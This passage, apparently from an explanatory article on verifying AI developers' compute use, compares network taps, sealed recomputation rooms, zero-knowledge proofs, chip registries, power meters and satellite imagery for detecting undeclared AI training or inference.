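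Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The developer sends the matching traffic, with the settings needed for a rerun, to a sealed-off room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, including one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the work, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters' outputs agree.

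Each party can use GPUs it does not trust. A small, simple device gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed answer, so a compromised GPU cannot copy it. The device then compares the GPU's answer with the claimed one.

An interposer in the developer's servers would help the developer very little here, because the evidence is traffic recorded from the cables and does not depend on a key in those servers. To deceive the verifier, the developer would have to get data past the taps, compromise the verifier's equipment, or invent a computation that reproduced the recorded traffic.

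Sealing every path past the taps would be very difficult, but Cankaya thinks hidden channels can realistically be kept below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years. The evaluation room needs much stricter protection because it holds the developer's secrets, and leaking even a few bits of them could matter.

The design suits running finished models better than training them. A group of a few hundred GPUs can answer users' requests with little outside traffic. A training run may span the whole cluster, so either the guarded group has to be equally large or the taps have to record the much faster connections between GPUs. Cankaya considers it an open question whether those connections can be tapped quickly and cheaply.

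Some components do not exist yet, including a hard-wired version of the device that strips hidden messages from network traffic. The draft also does not settle how the two sides would tell a technical fault from cheating. Cankaya thinks the system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these figures are targets, not estimates.

Harack and colleagues think that separate verification devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic, because they expect that close monitoring could require millions of devices and that recording all traffic between AI chips would require changes to the hardware around them. For training, Baker and colleagues' view seems more realistic.

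Cankaya's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which would make the evaluation room unnecessary because they let the developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. One existing system takes 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. By Cankaya's calculation, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Random sampling works for millions of separate requests, where a few violations may do little harm, but it could miss a single false segment that a training run depends on.

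### Finding machines that nobody declared

None of these methods covers a building that the inspectors do not know about. Cankaya's system requires guarded premises, and recomputation requires a run that the developer has reported. Aarne and Petrie would add a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain, and warn that a state could stockpile chips that lack the new protections.

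Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The human layers could start with relatively little preparation, while the technical ones still need research.

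Power meters could help find hidden work in a known data centre. If inspectors estimate from reruns that the declared training needed 90 days of full power, but the meters recorded 100, they can ask about the other ten. Baker and colleagues caution that such measurements are imprecise and work best when a small share of undeclared work does not matter. But Gloria Z's calculation showed that even 1% of a large data centre can matter.

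To find hidden buildings and rooms, Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared satellite images,
suppliers' records and checks of a facility's design during construction, as the IAEA does. A developer could build underground or underwater to avoid satellites. But few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and hiring one would give more people a chance to report the project.
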